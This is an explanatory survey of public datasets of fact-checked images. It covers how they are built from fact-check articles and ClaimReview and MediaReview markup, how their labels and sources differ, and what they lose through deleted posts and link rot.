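# Datasets of fact-checked images: how they are built from fact-check articles and what they leave out

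## Fact-check articles as a source of labelled images

A fact-checked image dataset is a collection of images that circulated online, each paired with a claim people made about it and a verdict on that claim from professional fact-checkers. Researchers use these datasets to test, and sometimes to train, software that detects misleading images. The verdicts come from fact-check articles, which newsrooms and specialist organisations publish for ordinary readers. In each article, a journalist examines the evidence on a claim and gives a verdict, such as false, misleading or true. A dataset builder turns the verdict into a label, the answer that the software has to reproduce. Most of these datasets label the image-claim pair, because the same photograph can accompany a true claim in one post and a false one in the next.

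### What an article contains

In August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a social media post showed hundreds of people packed into a military aircraft and described them as 800 passengers of the Indian Air Force. The Indian fact-checking organisation Factly checked the post in *2013 evacuation image from typhoon-hit Philippines*, which has the parts that most fact-check articles share. The article opens with a description of the post, a copy of the image and a link to an archived version. Short entries headed "Claim" and "Fact" follow, and then an account of the investigation. Factly ran a reverse image search, which returns web pages showing the same or similar images, and found the photograph on the US Air Force's website. The photograph dated from 2013, when American aircraft evacuated residents of Tacloban in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan.

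Factly also guessed that the error came from an American C-17 flight out of Kabul on 16 August 2021. That plane carried 800 people according to a cockpit recording, though officials later settled on 640. India's own C-17 had brought home far fewer. Factly rated the claim "misleading".

Other publishers arrange the same parts differently. The Philippine outlet VERA Files puts the headings "What was claimed" and "Our verdict" at the top, as in *OLD photos passed off as aftermath of June 12 Air India plane crash* (2025), which traced two of the circulating photographs to a crash in 2010. In each case the article contains a copy of the image, but the original post that presented the image with the claim is elsewhere and may have disappeared.

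### Who counts as a fact-checker

Anyone can publish in this format, so dataset builders need a rule for which publishers to trust. Many use the signatory list of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), based at the Poynter Institute, a journalism institute in Florida. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, published by the IFCN, requires a signatory to be a legally registered organisation that regularly publishes non-partisan fact-checks. No state, party or politician may control its editorial work. It must give its sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check, and test the key elements of a claim against more than one named source if more than one exists. It must also publish its methods, its main funders and a corrections policy.

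Independent assessors check each applicant to the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews their assessment. Applicants pay a 200-dollar fee for the outside assessor, according to the network's *Application process for the IFCN code of principles*. An applicant that fails more than four criteria pays again for another review, though the network can waive the cost.

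These conditions leave out many fact-checkers. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 141 organisations in 71 countries answered its February 2026 survey. They made up 77.5% of signatories, which implies about 182 in all. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, so a dataset restricted to signatories draws on fewer than half of them. Under the Code, signatories should also choose claims mainly for their reach and importance, so an archive of fact-checks is far from a random sample of images online.

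The Code does not set a common rating scale. In *Photo from 2013 viral as Modi govt rescues 800 Indians by IAF C-17 aircraft*, Alt News, another Indian organisation, traced the same aircraft photograph to the same evacuation but called the claim false where Factly had called it misleading. That difference is mostly one of wording, but some disagreements are about substance. In February 2022, years-old photographs of people kneeling in the snow went viral with a caption about Ukrainian Christians praying for their country "in this phase of war danger". Romero (2022), in *Photos of Ukrainians praying "in this phase of war danger"*, rated the claim half-true for the American site PolitiFact, since the photographs do show Ukrainians in prayer. HKBU Fact Check, a team at Hong Kong Baptist University, rated much the same claim false in *Does this photo show a cohort of Ukrainian Christians praying*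 (2022). Both ratings are defensible, but a dataset builder who has only the labels "true" and "false" may label the same image and caption differently depending on which site the record came from.

### ClaimReview and MediaReview

Publishers can attach a machine-readable summary to an article, usually in the ClaimReview format, whose development the Duke Reporters' Lab has led since 2015. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of misleading media led by Google researchers, reports that 60% of the fact-checkers the IFCN surveyed used ClaimReview in 2023. Ryan (2024) explains the fields in *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?*, using a PolitiFact entry as the example. The entry contains the claim (a statement by Taylor Swift about Senator Marsha Blackburn's voting record), the speaker's name, the dates and web addresses of the Instagram post and the article,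 and the rating in words, "Mostly True". It also includes an optional numerical rating, 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Organisations without a numerical scale leave this field blank, and no standard relates one organisation's numbers to another's.

Fact-checkers fill in the entries themselves. The Reporters' Lab collects them, removes entries from publishers that do not qualify for its own database, removes some duplicates, and leaves the rest largely unchanged. The collection, Fact-Check Insights, covers more than 200,000 fact-checks, many with empty fields.

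The ClaimReview part of Fact-Check Insights has no field for the image being fact-checked, which is a problem for anyone building an image dataset. Its three image fields hold the fact-checker's logo, a picture of the speaker and a graphic of the rating.

MediaReview, a companion format for images, video and audio, fills part of that gap. The Reporters' Lab began work on it in 2019 with Google, Facebook, the IFCN and others, starting from a *Washington Post* guide to manipulated video. By February 2022, 43 outlets in 22 countries had made 1,156 test entries, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *MediaReview* (2022). An entry gives the address of the post that contained the media, a rating of the media's authenticity, a link to the unaltered version if one exists and a short description of the true context. The rating "Missing Context", for example, means "presenting unaltered media in an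 inaccurate manner".

These ratings describe the media, not whether the claim is true. During the tests, fact-checkers often chose "Original" for authentic videos in which somebody says something false. A builder who treated "Original" as "true" would mislabel those videos. The claim's verdict has to come from a ClaimReview entry or from the article's text. MediaReview and ClaimReview entries both include the article's address, so a builder can join them if the publisher filled in both.

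MediaReview stores only a link to the image. Because platforms and users delete posts, fact-checkers often link to an archived copy. When the Reporters' Lab went back to the archive links, 33% no longer displayed the media.

### How an image misleads

Dufour and colleagues sort misleading images by how people make them misleading. In a context manipulation, the most common kind in their sample, the image comes with a false account of when or where it was taken, who it shows or what was happening. The image itself is usually unaltered, and researchers commonly call it an out-of-context image. For example, one post presented a picture of the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore as the Tower One Hotel in Nakuru, Kenya.

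A content manipulation alters a picture, or generates one from nothing, so that it supports the claim and looks natural. The result is called a manipulated image or a fabricated image. An old example is a picture of a flooded subway station with a shark pasted into it. Tesfaye's *False Image Claims Ethiopian Military Is 45 km From the Red Sea* examines a newer one from October 2025, an AI-generated picture of supposed Ethiopian soldiers that drew more than 18,000 likes in a day. Tesfaye's team also found similar fabrications with identical captions and almost the same background and poses.

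Dufour and colleagues' remaining main category, the text-based image, is a written claim in the form of a picture, and nothing else in the frame has any bearing on the claim. One image in their paper has text claiming that cannabis oil and vitamin B17 destroy cancer cells and that the US Food and Drug Administration has banned both. Finding out where the picture came from would do little to settle whether this is true, so a fact-checker has to check the text like any other medical claim.

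The categories overlap. Text on a picture can also give it a false context. For example, words overlaid on a rendering of a temple in West Bengal presented it as the Ram Mandir, a different temple. Dufour and colleagues count changes to lettering that belongs to the scene, such as an airline's name on a fuselage, as content manipulation.

### One record, from article to dataset

Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, built a dataset of 1,676 fact-checked images called 5Pils. The name refers to the five "pillars" of image verification, a checklist that journalists use: whether the image was used before, who made it, and when, where and why it was made. One record is for a photograph that was claimed to show the civil war in northern Ethiopia. The fact-checker found that it showed a joint exercise of American and Ethiopian troops. Addis Standard, an Ethiopian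 news outlet, had posted it on its verified Twitter account on 16 August 2019, more than a year before the war began in November 2020, with a caption naming soldiers of the US Army's 502nd Infantry Regiment.

The dataset records this finding as five answers: the image had been used before, the source is Addis Standard, the date is 16 August 2019, the location is the Hurso Training Center in Ethiopia, and the motivation was to showcase the joint exercise.

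Two of these answers do not quite fit their questions. Tonglet and colleagues define the source as the person who captured or created the image and the date as when it was captured, but the record gives the outlet that shared the photograph and the day it did so. The US military's picture library includes a photograph from the same exercise, in Air University's *US forces serve as a constabulary*, with a caption that opens with the same words. Sergeant Aubry Buzek took it on 19 July 2019. It is uncertain whether this is the same photograph, but if it is, the date in the record is four weeks late.

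This hardly mattered to the fact-checker, since any date before the war refutes the claim. But a dataset treats the date as the correct answer, so a system that correctly replied "19 July 2019" would fail the exact-match test. It would get about 0.93 out of 1 on the researchers' more forgiving measure, which falls as the gap in years grows.

The Kabul photograph is also in 5Pils, and its full record is public in the project's code repository, UKP Lab's *Image, Tell me your story! Predicting the original meta-context of visual misinformation* (2024). Comparing that record with Factly's article gives a fair idea of what a dataset builder keeps, adds and leaves out.

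| Item | Factly's article | 5Pils record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A line of its own | The same claim, reworded |
| Verdict | "Misleading" | No field |
| Original post | Link to an archived copy | No field |
| Image | Copy on Factly's website | Address of that copy |
| Date of the photograph | 2013 | 2013, plus 14 January 2013 in machine-readable form |
| Claimed place and date | Kabul, "recent" | Kabul, Afghanistan; 2021 |
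| Kind of image | Explained in prose | "Out-of-context" |
| Method | Explained in prose | "Reverse image search" |

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did the extraction, and most of what it added restates Factly's text more tidily. However, Factly gave only the year of the photograph, so the day and month in the machine-readable date must have been added during processing. Alt News found the Air Force's record of the photograph, which dates it to 17 November 2013, ten months after the date in the dataset.

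5Pils leaves out verdicts by design, because it tests whether software can recover an image's true origin. To make a dataset for predicting verdicts, the builder must also map "misleading", "half-true" and dozens of other ratings onto a few shared labels. The official release, the *5Pils dataset* (2024), contains only annotations, and users download the images separately.

### Fact-checked, weakly labelled and synthetic data

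In fact-checked data, each label comes from an investigation of that particular claim. Weak labels come from signals that are easier to collect. Fakeddit, for instance, labels each post by the section of Reddit in which it appeared, as Dufour and colleagues note. In synthetic data, researchers make the misleading examples themselves. COSMOS does this by pairing images with text that does not belong to them. Such pairs meet the definition of an out-of-context image, but Dufour and colleagues object that they lack the intent and careful selection of a real deception. Many datasets mix their sources. Fact-checkers write mainly about false claims, so builders often take their true examples from news outlets, according to *M4FC* (2025), a paper that introduces a multilingual dataset.

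Researchers divide a dataset into a training set, from which the software learns, and a test set, which they hold back to grade it. 5Pils also has a small validation set for tuning, and it is split by date, so the test images are the most recent. Accuracy is the share of test items that the software labels correctly. Class balance is the proportion of items under each label. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without it, because if nine in ten claims are false, a program that labels every claim false is 90% accurate.

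## Public datasets that pair images with fact-checkers' verdicts

*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) compares its dataset of fact-checked claims with 23 others that include images or videos. By the paper's count, only 12 of the 23 consist entirely of real claims or close derivations of them, and not all of those 12 take their labels from fact-checkers.

This section covers datasets that meet three conditions: the image circulated with the claim in the real world (circulation), a professional fact-checker judged the claim (verdict), and researchers can obtain the data (access).

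Synthetic datasets are excluded here because their misleading image-caption pairs never circulated. One widely used example, NewsCLIPpings, has 85,360 items, and its misleading ones pair news photographs with captions from other, similar news photographs. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) tested three detectors that labelled 88% to 94% of the NewsCLIPpings test items correctly. They labelled only 47% to 56% correctly in 5Pils-OOC, where the misleading captions come from fact-checks and guessing would score 50%. Some of that drop has causes other than the source of the captions. Most of the 5Pils-OOC images are from East Africa and South Asia, they tend to be of lower quality, and web searches return noisier evidence about them. The items are still answerable, since a language model given the correct context of each image got 95.9% right.

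This section excludes datasets that other researchers cannot access. One example is the dataset that came with FauxBuster, a 2018 system for spotting misleading photographs. In *Fact-Checking Meets Fauxtography*, Zlatkova, Nakov and Koychev (2019) wanted to compare their method with FauxBuster but could not, because its data were not freely accessible.

The verdict condition is the hardest to apply, because many datasets meet it for some of their items and not for others.

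### Hard cases

Fakeddit most clearly fails the requirement for fact-checkers' verdicts, because it labels each post by the section of Reddit where it appeared, and nobody checked the individual claim. The images did circulate, and the data are public. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Fakeddit contains 680,798 Reddit posts with both an image and a caption, 413,197 of them labelled misleading and 267,601 truthful. In what they call a rough estimate from 300 random posts, Papadopoulos and colleagues judged that only about 14% were misinformation in which image and caption worked together. Another 40% or so were mostly memes, visual jokes and similar material that few people would call misinformation.

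MOCHEG, introduced in *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022), has a different limitation because its verdicts apply to text claims rather than images. The claims come from fact-checks and have professional verdicts, while the images are part of the evidence for or against them. An article that refutes a statement about vaccines might include a photograph of a clinic, for instance, and the verdict "false" would not apply to the photograph. MOCHEG is a reasonable choice for testing whether software can use pictures as evidence, but it cannot show whether software recognises a misleading picture.

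FACTIFY, from 2022, has 50,000 claims with images, and a later version, FACTIFY 3M, has three million. Rothermel and colleagues class both as mixtures of real and synthetic claims, so some of the claims in each never circulated. A researcher who wants only fact-checked items would have to trace every item back to its source.

Of the four, XFacta (2025) comes closest to qualifying. Its 2,400 items are real, but the comparison in *M4FC* lists their sources as news outlets and Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. A note can be right, and it can link to a fact-check article, but its writers are volunteers who have not signed up to anything like the International Fact-Checking Network's code. XFacta therefore does not meet the verdict requirement if "fact-checker" means a professional organisation.

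### Four early datasets and what replaced them

Zlatkova and colleagues built Fauxtography, the first of these datasets, from Snopes, an American fact-checking site with a section for photographs. They collected 838 image-claim pairs, of which Snopes had rated 641 false and 197 true. One false claim describes a plush toy as a "palm-sized rabbit". To get more true items, they added 395 captioned photographs from the "Pictures of the Year" lists of the news agency Reuters, bringing the total to 1,233. No fact-checker had examined the Reuters captions, which make up two thirds of the true items. Zlatkova and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recognise Reuters items instead of true claims. Their own system's accuracy was 63.2% on Snopes items alone and 80.1% when the test also included Reuters items.

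Fauxtography includes only claims rated "True" or "False" and leaves out those Snopes rated "Miscaptioned", the rating that best fits an authentic photograph with a false description. VERITE, by Papadopoulos and colleagues, does the reverse, taking only miscaptioned items from Snopes and Reuters and excluding claims rated simply false. Although both datasets draw on the Snopes archive, their false items should not overlap unless Snopes changed a rating in between. VERITE has largely replaced Fauxtography as an English test of miscaptioned images, while AVerImaTeC covers a wider range of claims.

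COSMOS (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) contains about 200,000 unlabelled news photographs with 450,000 captions for training, and a labelled test set of 1,700 images from Snopes and news sites. Each test image has two captions, and its label records whether they put the image in conflicting contexts, not whether either caption is true. Aneja and colleagues write that a pair of captions that agree with each other "makes no conclusions regarding the veracity of the statements". They assigned the labels themselves, at about 45 seconds per pair. Fact-checkers had checked the claims taken from Snopes but did not assign the labels, so COSMOS only partly counts as a dataset that pairs images with fact-checkers' verdicts.

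Two competitions on "cheapfakes", misleading media that need no sophisticated technology, reused the dataset anyway. *MMSys'21 Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (2021) released 1,000 of the test images and kept a hidden set for grading. *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes* (2022) added a task closer to real use, deciding whether an image paired with a single caption is genuine, but its public test set had only 100 images.

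Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a model that read only the captions reached 72.6% accuracy on COSMOS, while versions that also received the image reached 61.8% and 66.9%. They attribute this partly to items in which the photograph only illustrates a false statement, which made up 41% of a sample of 200. They designed a replacement, VERITE, so that neither the image nor the caption alone reveals the answer.

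For *MuMiN*, Nielsen and McConville (2022) gathered 128,070 claims from 115 organisations through Google's search service for fact-checks. They trained a classifier to sort the free-text verdicts into "misinformation", "factual" and "other", counting "half true" as misinformation, and dropped the claims classed as "other". They then searched Twitter for posts from the day of each claim and the three days before it, translated the posts into English, and linked a post to a claim when a language model scored the two texts as similar enough. The largest version has 12,914 claims in 41 languages, 21.6 million tweets and 6,573 images.

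The verdicts in MuMiN apply to claims, and the images come from the tweets and articles linked to those claims, so the fact-checker may never have seen the image. In one of Nielsen and McConville's examples, the claim is that a photograph shows Aung San Suu Kyi during her detention in Myanmar's coup of February 2021, and the linked article is a news report that the army had detained her, which was true. The similarity score was 75.03%, just high enough for two of the dataset's three versions. If the fact-checker had rated the claim about the photograph false, the accurate news report would carry the label "misinformation". Nielsen and McConville acknowledge that the automatic linking produces wrong labels and suggest using the stricter versions as a partial remedy.

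The images also helped very little. Nielsen and McConville trained a model to classify tweets from their images alone. On the largest version of MuMiN, it had a macro F1, which weights the rare and common classes equally, of 48.7%, about the same as a program that always gives the more common answer. MuMiN pairs claims with fact-checkers' verdicts but does not reliably do so for images. VERITAS has replaced it as the large, automatically built, multilingual dataset, and takes its images from the original posts that the fact-checkers examined.

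**MR2**, a 2023 dataset, has 14,700 images and as many claims, in English and Chinese, according to the comparison in *M4FC*. Its false items come from fact-checks. Its true items come from news outlets, so, like Fauxtography's Reuters photographs, they have no fact-checker's verdict. Each item also comes with text and images from the web as evidence. That was an advance, but *M4FC* lists the evidence as leaky, meaning that it can include pages that give the verdict away. AVerImaTeC and M4FC are better for work with evidence because they exclude fact-checkers' pages and anything published after the claim. MR2 has more images than either of them or VERITAS.

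### The datasets in current use

VERITE starts from 338 fact-check articles, 260 by Snopes and 78 by Reuters. Each article supplies a photograph, the false caption that circulated with it and a true caption based on the fact-checker's findings. For 324 of the true captions, Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched for a similar but wrong photograph, such as a collapsed railway bridge in Chile for a caption about one in Russia. Only the 338 pairs with false captions are known to have been posted by anyone.

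5Pils meets the criteria for circulation and access, but its records leave out the verdict. All of its images come from fact-checks by Factly, PesaCheck in Kenya or 211Check in South Sudan. 5Pils-OOC, a dataset derived from it, adds labels for 624 of these images. Each appears twice, once with the false caption that the fact-checkers examined and once with an accurate caption that GPT-4 wrote from the facts in the 5Pils record. Half of the 1,248 items in 5Pils-OOC are therefore real claims with professional verdicts.

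ClaimReview2024+ has only 300 claims, all of them real according to Rothermel and colleagues. It came out in 2025 with DEFAME, an automated fact-checking system.

AVerImaTeC has 1,297 claims that annotators extracted by hand from fact-check articles. According to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), each claim comes with the questions a checker would need to answer, the answers, and web evidence from before the claim appeared. The verdict has to follow from that evidence, so it is the annotators' own conclusion rather than the fact-checker's rating. Cao and colleagues ran a competition on the dataset in which a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found enough of the right evidence. The winner scored 0.55 out of 1, against 0.11 for the organisers' baseline.

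M4FC takes its material from 22 organisations in 17 countries, all members of the International Fact-Checking Network. Its six tasks include predicting the verdict, writing out the claim from a screenshot of a post, and checking a suspected location against maps and satellite images. The location task has only 195 items, made by pairing each of about 65 images with one correct and two incorrect locations. Verdict prediction has several settings, including one that keeps the natural proportions, in which most claims are false, and one that replaces some false claims with true ones that GPT-4o wrote. *M4FC* recommends only the English version with natural proportions for training, because wording in the others can give away the answer.

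VERITAS is by far the largest by number of claims. Rothermel and colleagues began with about 398,000 ClaimReview entries, kept those from publishers they considered credible, and ended with 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations. The dataset has 1,000 claims for each quarter from the start of 2020 to March 2026. A group of language models read each article and labelled the claim with a score from −1 to 1. About half the claims are false ones rewritten to be true, which leaves around 12,500 that people made. Some claims are text only, so researchers studying images have to filter these out.

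### The datasets side by side

The figures below come from each dataset's own paper or documentation, except those for MR2 and ClaimReview2024+, which come from comparisons in *M4FC* and by Rothermel and colleagues. A dash marks something those comparisons do not cover.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Claims | Languages | Source of false items | Source of true items | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
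| Fauxtography | 2019 | 1,233 | 1,233 | 1 | Snopes | Snopes (197), Reuters photographs (395) | True, false | GitLab |
| COSMOS test set | 2021 | 1,700 | 3,400 captions | 1 | Snopes | News outlets | Captions conflict, or do not | Request form |
| MuMiN | 2022 | 6,573 | 12,914 | 41 | Fact-checks | Fact-checks | Misinformation, factual | Tweet numbers only |
| MR2 | 2023 | 14,700 | 14,700 | 2 | Fact-checks | News outlets | Three classes | – |
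| VERITE | 2023 | 662 | 1,000 pairs | 1 | Snopes and Reuters (338), researchers' own pairings (324) | Captions based on the same articles | True, miscaptioned, out of context | GitHub |
| 5Pils | 2024 | 1,676 | 1,676 | 1 | Factly, PesaCheck, 211Check | Not separated | Five answers about the image's origin | GitHub, images separate |
| 5Pils-OOC | 2025 | 624 | 1,248 | 1 | Same three organisations | Captions by GPT-4 | Accurate, out of context | GitHub |
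| ClaimReview2024+ | 2025 | – | 300 | 1 | Fact-checks | – | Four classes | – |
| AVerImaTeC | 2025 | About 1,880 | 1,297 | 1 | Fact-checks | Fact-checks | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting | Non-commercial licence, hidden test set |
| M4FC | 2025 | 4,982 | 6,980 | 10 | 22 organisations | Same articles, plus claims by GPT-4o | True, false | GitHub |
| VERITAS | 2026 | 8,692, plus 5,334 videos | 25,000 | 54 | 104 organisations | Mostly rewritten false claims | Scores from −1 to 1 | On request |

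The table is incomplete. *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* cites a collection of fact-checked images shared on WhatsApp during elections in Brazil and India, which seems to belong in the table. AMMeBA, the survey by Dufour and colleagues, is also a dataset, but its main labels describe how an image misleads, and it has no comparable split into true and false claims.

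Published comparisons differ on several of these numbers, mostly because they count different things. For COSMOS, the documentation, *COSMOS Dataset*, gives 1,700 test images and 3,400 captions, while Papadopoulos and colleagues list 1,700 pairs, because each image has one label. Both are right, but dividing the number of correct answers by 3,400 gives a meaningless accuracy. Some lists date COSMOS to 2021, when the preprint appeared, and others to 2023, when Aneja, Bregler and Niessner (2023) published it at a conference.

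The comparison in *M4FC* lists 1,297 images and 1,297 claims for AVerImaTeC, but the number of images is wrong. Cao and colleagues report an average of 1.49 images per claim in the training set and 1.38 in the other two sets, or about 1,880 images in total. Software that accepts only one image per claim will therefore miss part of the input.

M4FC has 6,980 claims but only 4,955 items for predicting verdicts. Each claim exists in one or two languages, so the larger number probably includes both versions of claims that have two. The smaller number is the better one for comparing M4FC with single-language datasets.

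Sources also disagree on how many verdict classes a dataset has. Rothermel and colleagues list MuMiN with three classes, but Nielsen and McConville removed the claims in the third class before releasing the data. Rothermel and colleagues also list M4FC with four classes, while *M4FC* describes the verdict task as a choice between true and false.

Dataset sizes can be compared more fairly by counting only the items that combine a real image, a real claim about it and a professional fact-check. On that count, Fauxtography has 838 items, VERITE 338 and 5Pils-OOC 624. AVerImaTeC keeps all 1,297, and M4FC keeps all 4,955 if the researcher uses its natural proportions. VERITAS has at most about 12,500, and fewer once text-only and video claims are removed. These datasets are small by machine learning standards, and they may also share items. Fauxtography, COSMOS and VERITE all draw on Snopes, so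 anyone who trains a model on one and tests it on another should first search for images that appear in both.

### Access and updates

Access to the public datasets varies. Fauxtography, VERITE, 5Pils, 5Pils-OOC and M4FC are available on code-sharing sites. To get COSMOS, a researcher fills in a form and receives a script that downloads the data. Cao and colleagues released AVerImaTeC under a licence that bars commercial use and kept its 352 test claims hidden for a competition, which left 945 claims public. Going by the percentages they report, only about 17 of those 945 are labelled "supported".

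Rothermel and colleagues share VERITAS only with eligible researchers who apply. They restrict access because of copyright, because they want to keep automated scrapers out, and because some of the posts have since disappeared from the web.

MuMiN is the hardest to use. Twitter's terms allowed Nielsen and McConville to release only the identification numbers of tweets and users, and because of the fact-checkers' copyright they published key phrases in place of the claims. Rebuilding the rest requires access to the API of Twitter, now X. Tweets that users have deleted cannot be recovered, so two teams that download the data a year apart will get different datasets. Nielsen and McConville warn that this makes results hard to reproduce.

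Most of these datasets are not updated after release. XFacta's builders said they would update it continuously, but its last change was more than eight months old when Rothermel and colleagues checked. Rothermel and colleagues have promised a new batch of VERITAS claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028. The newest batch when their paper appeared covered the first quarter of 2026, and on that schedule the second and third quarters should have followed by December 2026. The work looks affordable, since they estimate that each batch takes about 660 dollars in fees for commercial language models and roughly 116 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 15 hours on a server with eight high-end processors. The newest batch is the best one for testing, because the older claims and their verdicts may have been in a model's training data.

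## How an article is turned into a dataset record

Rothermel and colleagues reduced about 398,000 fact-check entries to the 25,000 claims in VERITAS through steps that nearly every dataset builder has to take. They found the articles, kept those from publishers they trusted, downloaded the text, tracked down the post that the fact-checker had examined, rewrote the claim so that it makes sense on its own, and converted the verdict to a common scale. They automated all of these steps and published how many items remained after each one.

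| Step | Remaining | Rejected | Dropped for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find entries | 398,000 | – | – |
| Keep accepted publishers | 335,000 | 64,000 | – |
| Download the article | 208,000 | 16,000 | 111,000 |
| Recover the original post | 94,000 | 105,000 | 9,000 |
| Rewrite the claim | 72,000 | 480 | 22,000 |
| Agree on a verdict | 36,000 | 318 | 36,000 |
| Release | 25,000 | – | Balanced sample |

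The figures in the last column are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting rounded numbers. Most of the entries they count were never processed, because Rothermel and colleagues already had enough. For instance, only 318 claims failed to get an agreed verdict, although the total fell from 72,000 to 36,000 at that step. More than half of the actual rejections happened at the step that recovers the original post.

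Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to build *RW-Post*, but they took everything from Snopes and cut 13,000 articles down to about 1,700 records. For *AVERIMATEC*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) paid people to write each claim and reconstruct how it was checked.

### Finding articles and choosing publishers

VERITAS draws on ClaimReview entries from January 2016 to March 2026. Rothermel and colleagues collected them from Google's fact-check search service, the public repository Data Commons, and the publishers' own pages. If they found the same entry in several places, they kept the publisher's copy, since it was most likely to be up to date.

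This method misses every fact-check without ClaimReview markup. Xu and colleagues avoided this by collecting articles directly from Snopes, but as a result their dataset covers only one publisher and one language.

Fact-checkers also make mistakes in the markup. Rothermel and colleagues threw out about 1,200 entries in which the claim was dated later than the article that checked it. A wrong date that falls before the article's date would pass this test. Such an error can matter because researchers use the claim's date to decide which web pages a system may consult.

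Rothermel and colleagues next filtered the entries by publisher. Of the 848 publishers, they kept those that had signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code or belonged to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which removed 16% of entries. They did not assess individual articles at this stage, so the filter keeps poor articles from accepted publishers and removes careful ones from others.

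Several organisations often check the same claim, which creates duplicates. Cao and colleagues compared the wording of the claims in their 2,353 starting articles, reviewed the similar pairs by hand and found 91 duplicates. Some duplicates remain because fact-checkers paraphrase, but Cao and colleagues estimate that these make up fewer than 5% of their claims. In VERITAS, 112 pairs of claims make mostly the same assertion in slightly different words. Rothermel and colleagues did not search rigorously for duplicates across languages, and the news agency AFP publishes some of its checks in more than one language.

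### Downloading the article

A ClaimReview entry gives a claim's rating but not the reasons for it, so dataset builders who want the reasons need the article. Rothermel and colleagues downloaded the pages and used a small language model to select the article text, leaving out advertisements and cookie notices. The model did not rewrite the text, which limited the errors it could introduce. About 8,800 pages were inaccessible, and another 7,300 were too short to be real articles.

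The length test matters because a download can succeed and still return the wrong text. In the competition on AVerImaTeC, Cao and colleagues gave the teams a collection of web pages to use as evidence. One team, HUMANE, found that some entries were empty because the sites required a login, and that others contained only menus, footers or cookie notices. When HUMANE downloaded the pages again with a tool that controls a real web browser, it gained 24.4% more text for checking the wording of the test claims and 15.7% more for checking their images. These percentages do not carry over to VERITAS because the pages were not fact-checks, but a builder who uses a simple downloader on fact-checking sites can expect the same kinds of failure.

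Xu and colleagues removed articles under 90 words or over 2,000 words, and images smaller than 200 by 200 pixels. The upper word limit keeps the text manageable for a language model, but it also removes the longest investigations.

Fact-check articles disappear too. During their two-year survey, Dufour and colleagues found that 633 of the articles on their list were no longer accessible.

### Recovering the original post

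Fact-checkers often mark or crop the image in their article. The original post has the clean image and the words people read with it. ClaimReview has a field for the post's address, but publishers had filled it in for only 13.3% of the entries in VERITAS. For the rest, Rothermel and colleagues had a language model look for the address in the article.

Finding the links to the fact-checked post is difficult because an article can contain dozens of links. Some lead to the post, some to an archived copy of it, and many to evidence or to the publisher's other articles. A link's address alone is rarely enough to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues therefore converted each Snopes page into plain text, kept every link in its original position and tagged it as an image, a video or a web page. GPT-4o could then use the surrounding sentence to decide what each link was for.

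Xu and colleagues checked 100 articles by hand. When an article contained a link to the post, the model had extracted it correctly in 76.4% of cases. Most of the errors were missed links, and few were wrong links. A wrong link does more harm to a dataset than a missing record, because it attaches the fact-checker's verdict to somebody else's post.

Some posts cannot be downloaded even when their addresses are known. Rothermel and colleagues gathered 495,642 addresses, often several for one claim, and 92% of them included the original location. They could not download a usable post for 105,000 of the roughly 199,000 articles that went through this step. They also skipped videos longer than five minutes or larger than 128 megabytes. Part of the loss came from their download tool, which retrieved far more images and videos after they improved it for the first quarter of 2026. The jump in claims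 with media that quarter is therefore not good evidence of a change in what people post.

#### Archives

Almost 40% of the addresses in VERITAS came with a link to an archived copy of the post, and Rothermel and colleagues used that copy if the original would not download. Two services, Perma.cc and Archive.today, hold about 80% of the copies, so the failure of either would be a serious loss. The services also tend to save images at reduced resolution, which makes small details harder to check. Dufour and colleagues note that not every fact-checker uses an archive and that the archives' overall reliability is unknown.

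#### Which posts disappear

Link rot is the gradual loss of working links. Dufour and colleagues could estimate its speed because their annotators opened the same links more than once, months apart. They found that links fail fastest just after the fact-check appears. The failure rate then falls, and later slowly rises again.

Dufour and colleagues argue that the losses are not random, because platforms remove misinformation deliberately. The most harmful or viral claims are therefore probably the most likely to disappear. If so, a dataset of only recoverable posts contains milder material than fact-checkers deal with. This remains an expectation because it is hard to compare the missing posts with the surviving ones.

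Research on other social media data gives some support to the idea that controversial posts are more likely to disappear. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that when researchers downloaded an old dataset of posts again, they recovered a smaller share of the posts on controversial topics such as QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, even though those posts were more recent. The paper also cites a finding that Chinese censors remove posts promoting collective action within 24 hours. However, it also discusses an earlier study by Zubiaga, who found that the text of such datasets stays largely representative after the losses. None of this work looked at fact-checked images, so a similar bias there is plausible, but its size is unknown.

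#### What builders do when the post is gone

Rothermel and colleagues drop the claim. So do Dufour and colleagues in the part of their survey that describes images in detail, where they accept only the original post or a working archived copy. This keeps the records clean but leaves the dataset fully exposed to the bias they warn about.

The alternative is to rebuild the post from what the article preserves. *RCMN* (2026), a dataset of misleading public messages that starts from Fact-Check Insights, does this. Its builders first follow the links in the article, and if the source is gone, they reconstruct the message from screenshots, quotations, embedded media or the fact-checker's description. Each record includes how much they recovered and how confident they are in it, so a researcher can check whether a test gives the same result on the fully recovered messages as on all of them.

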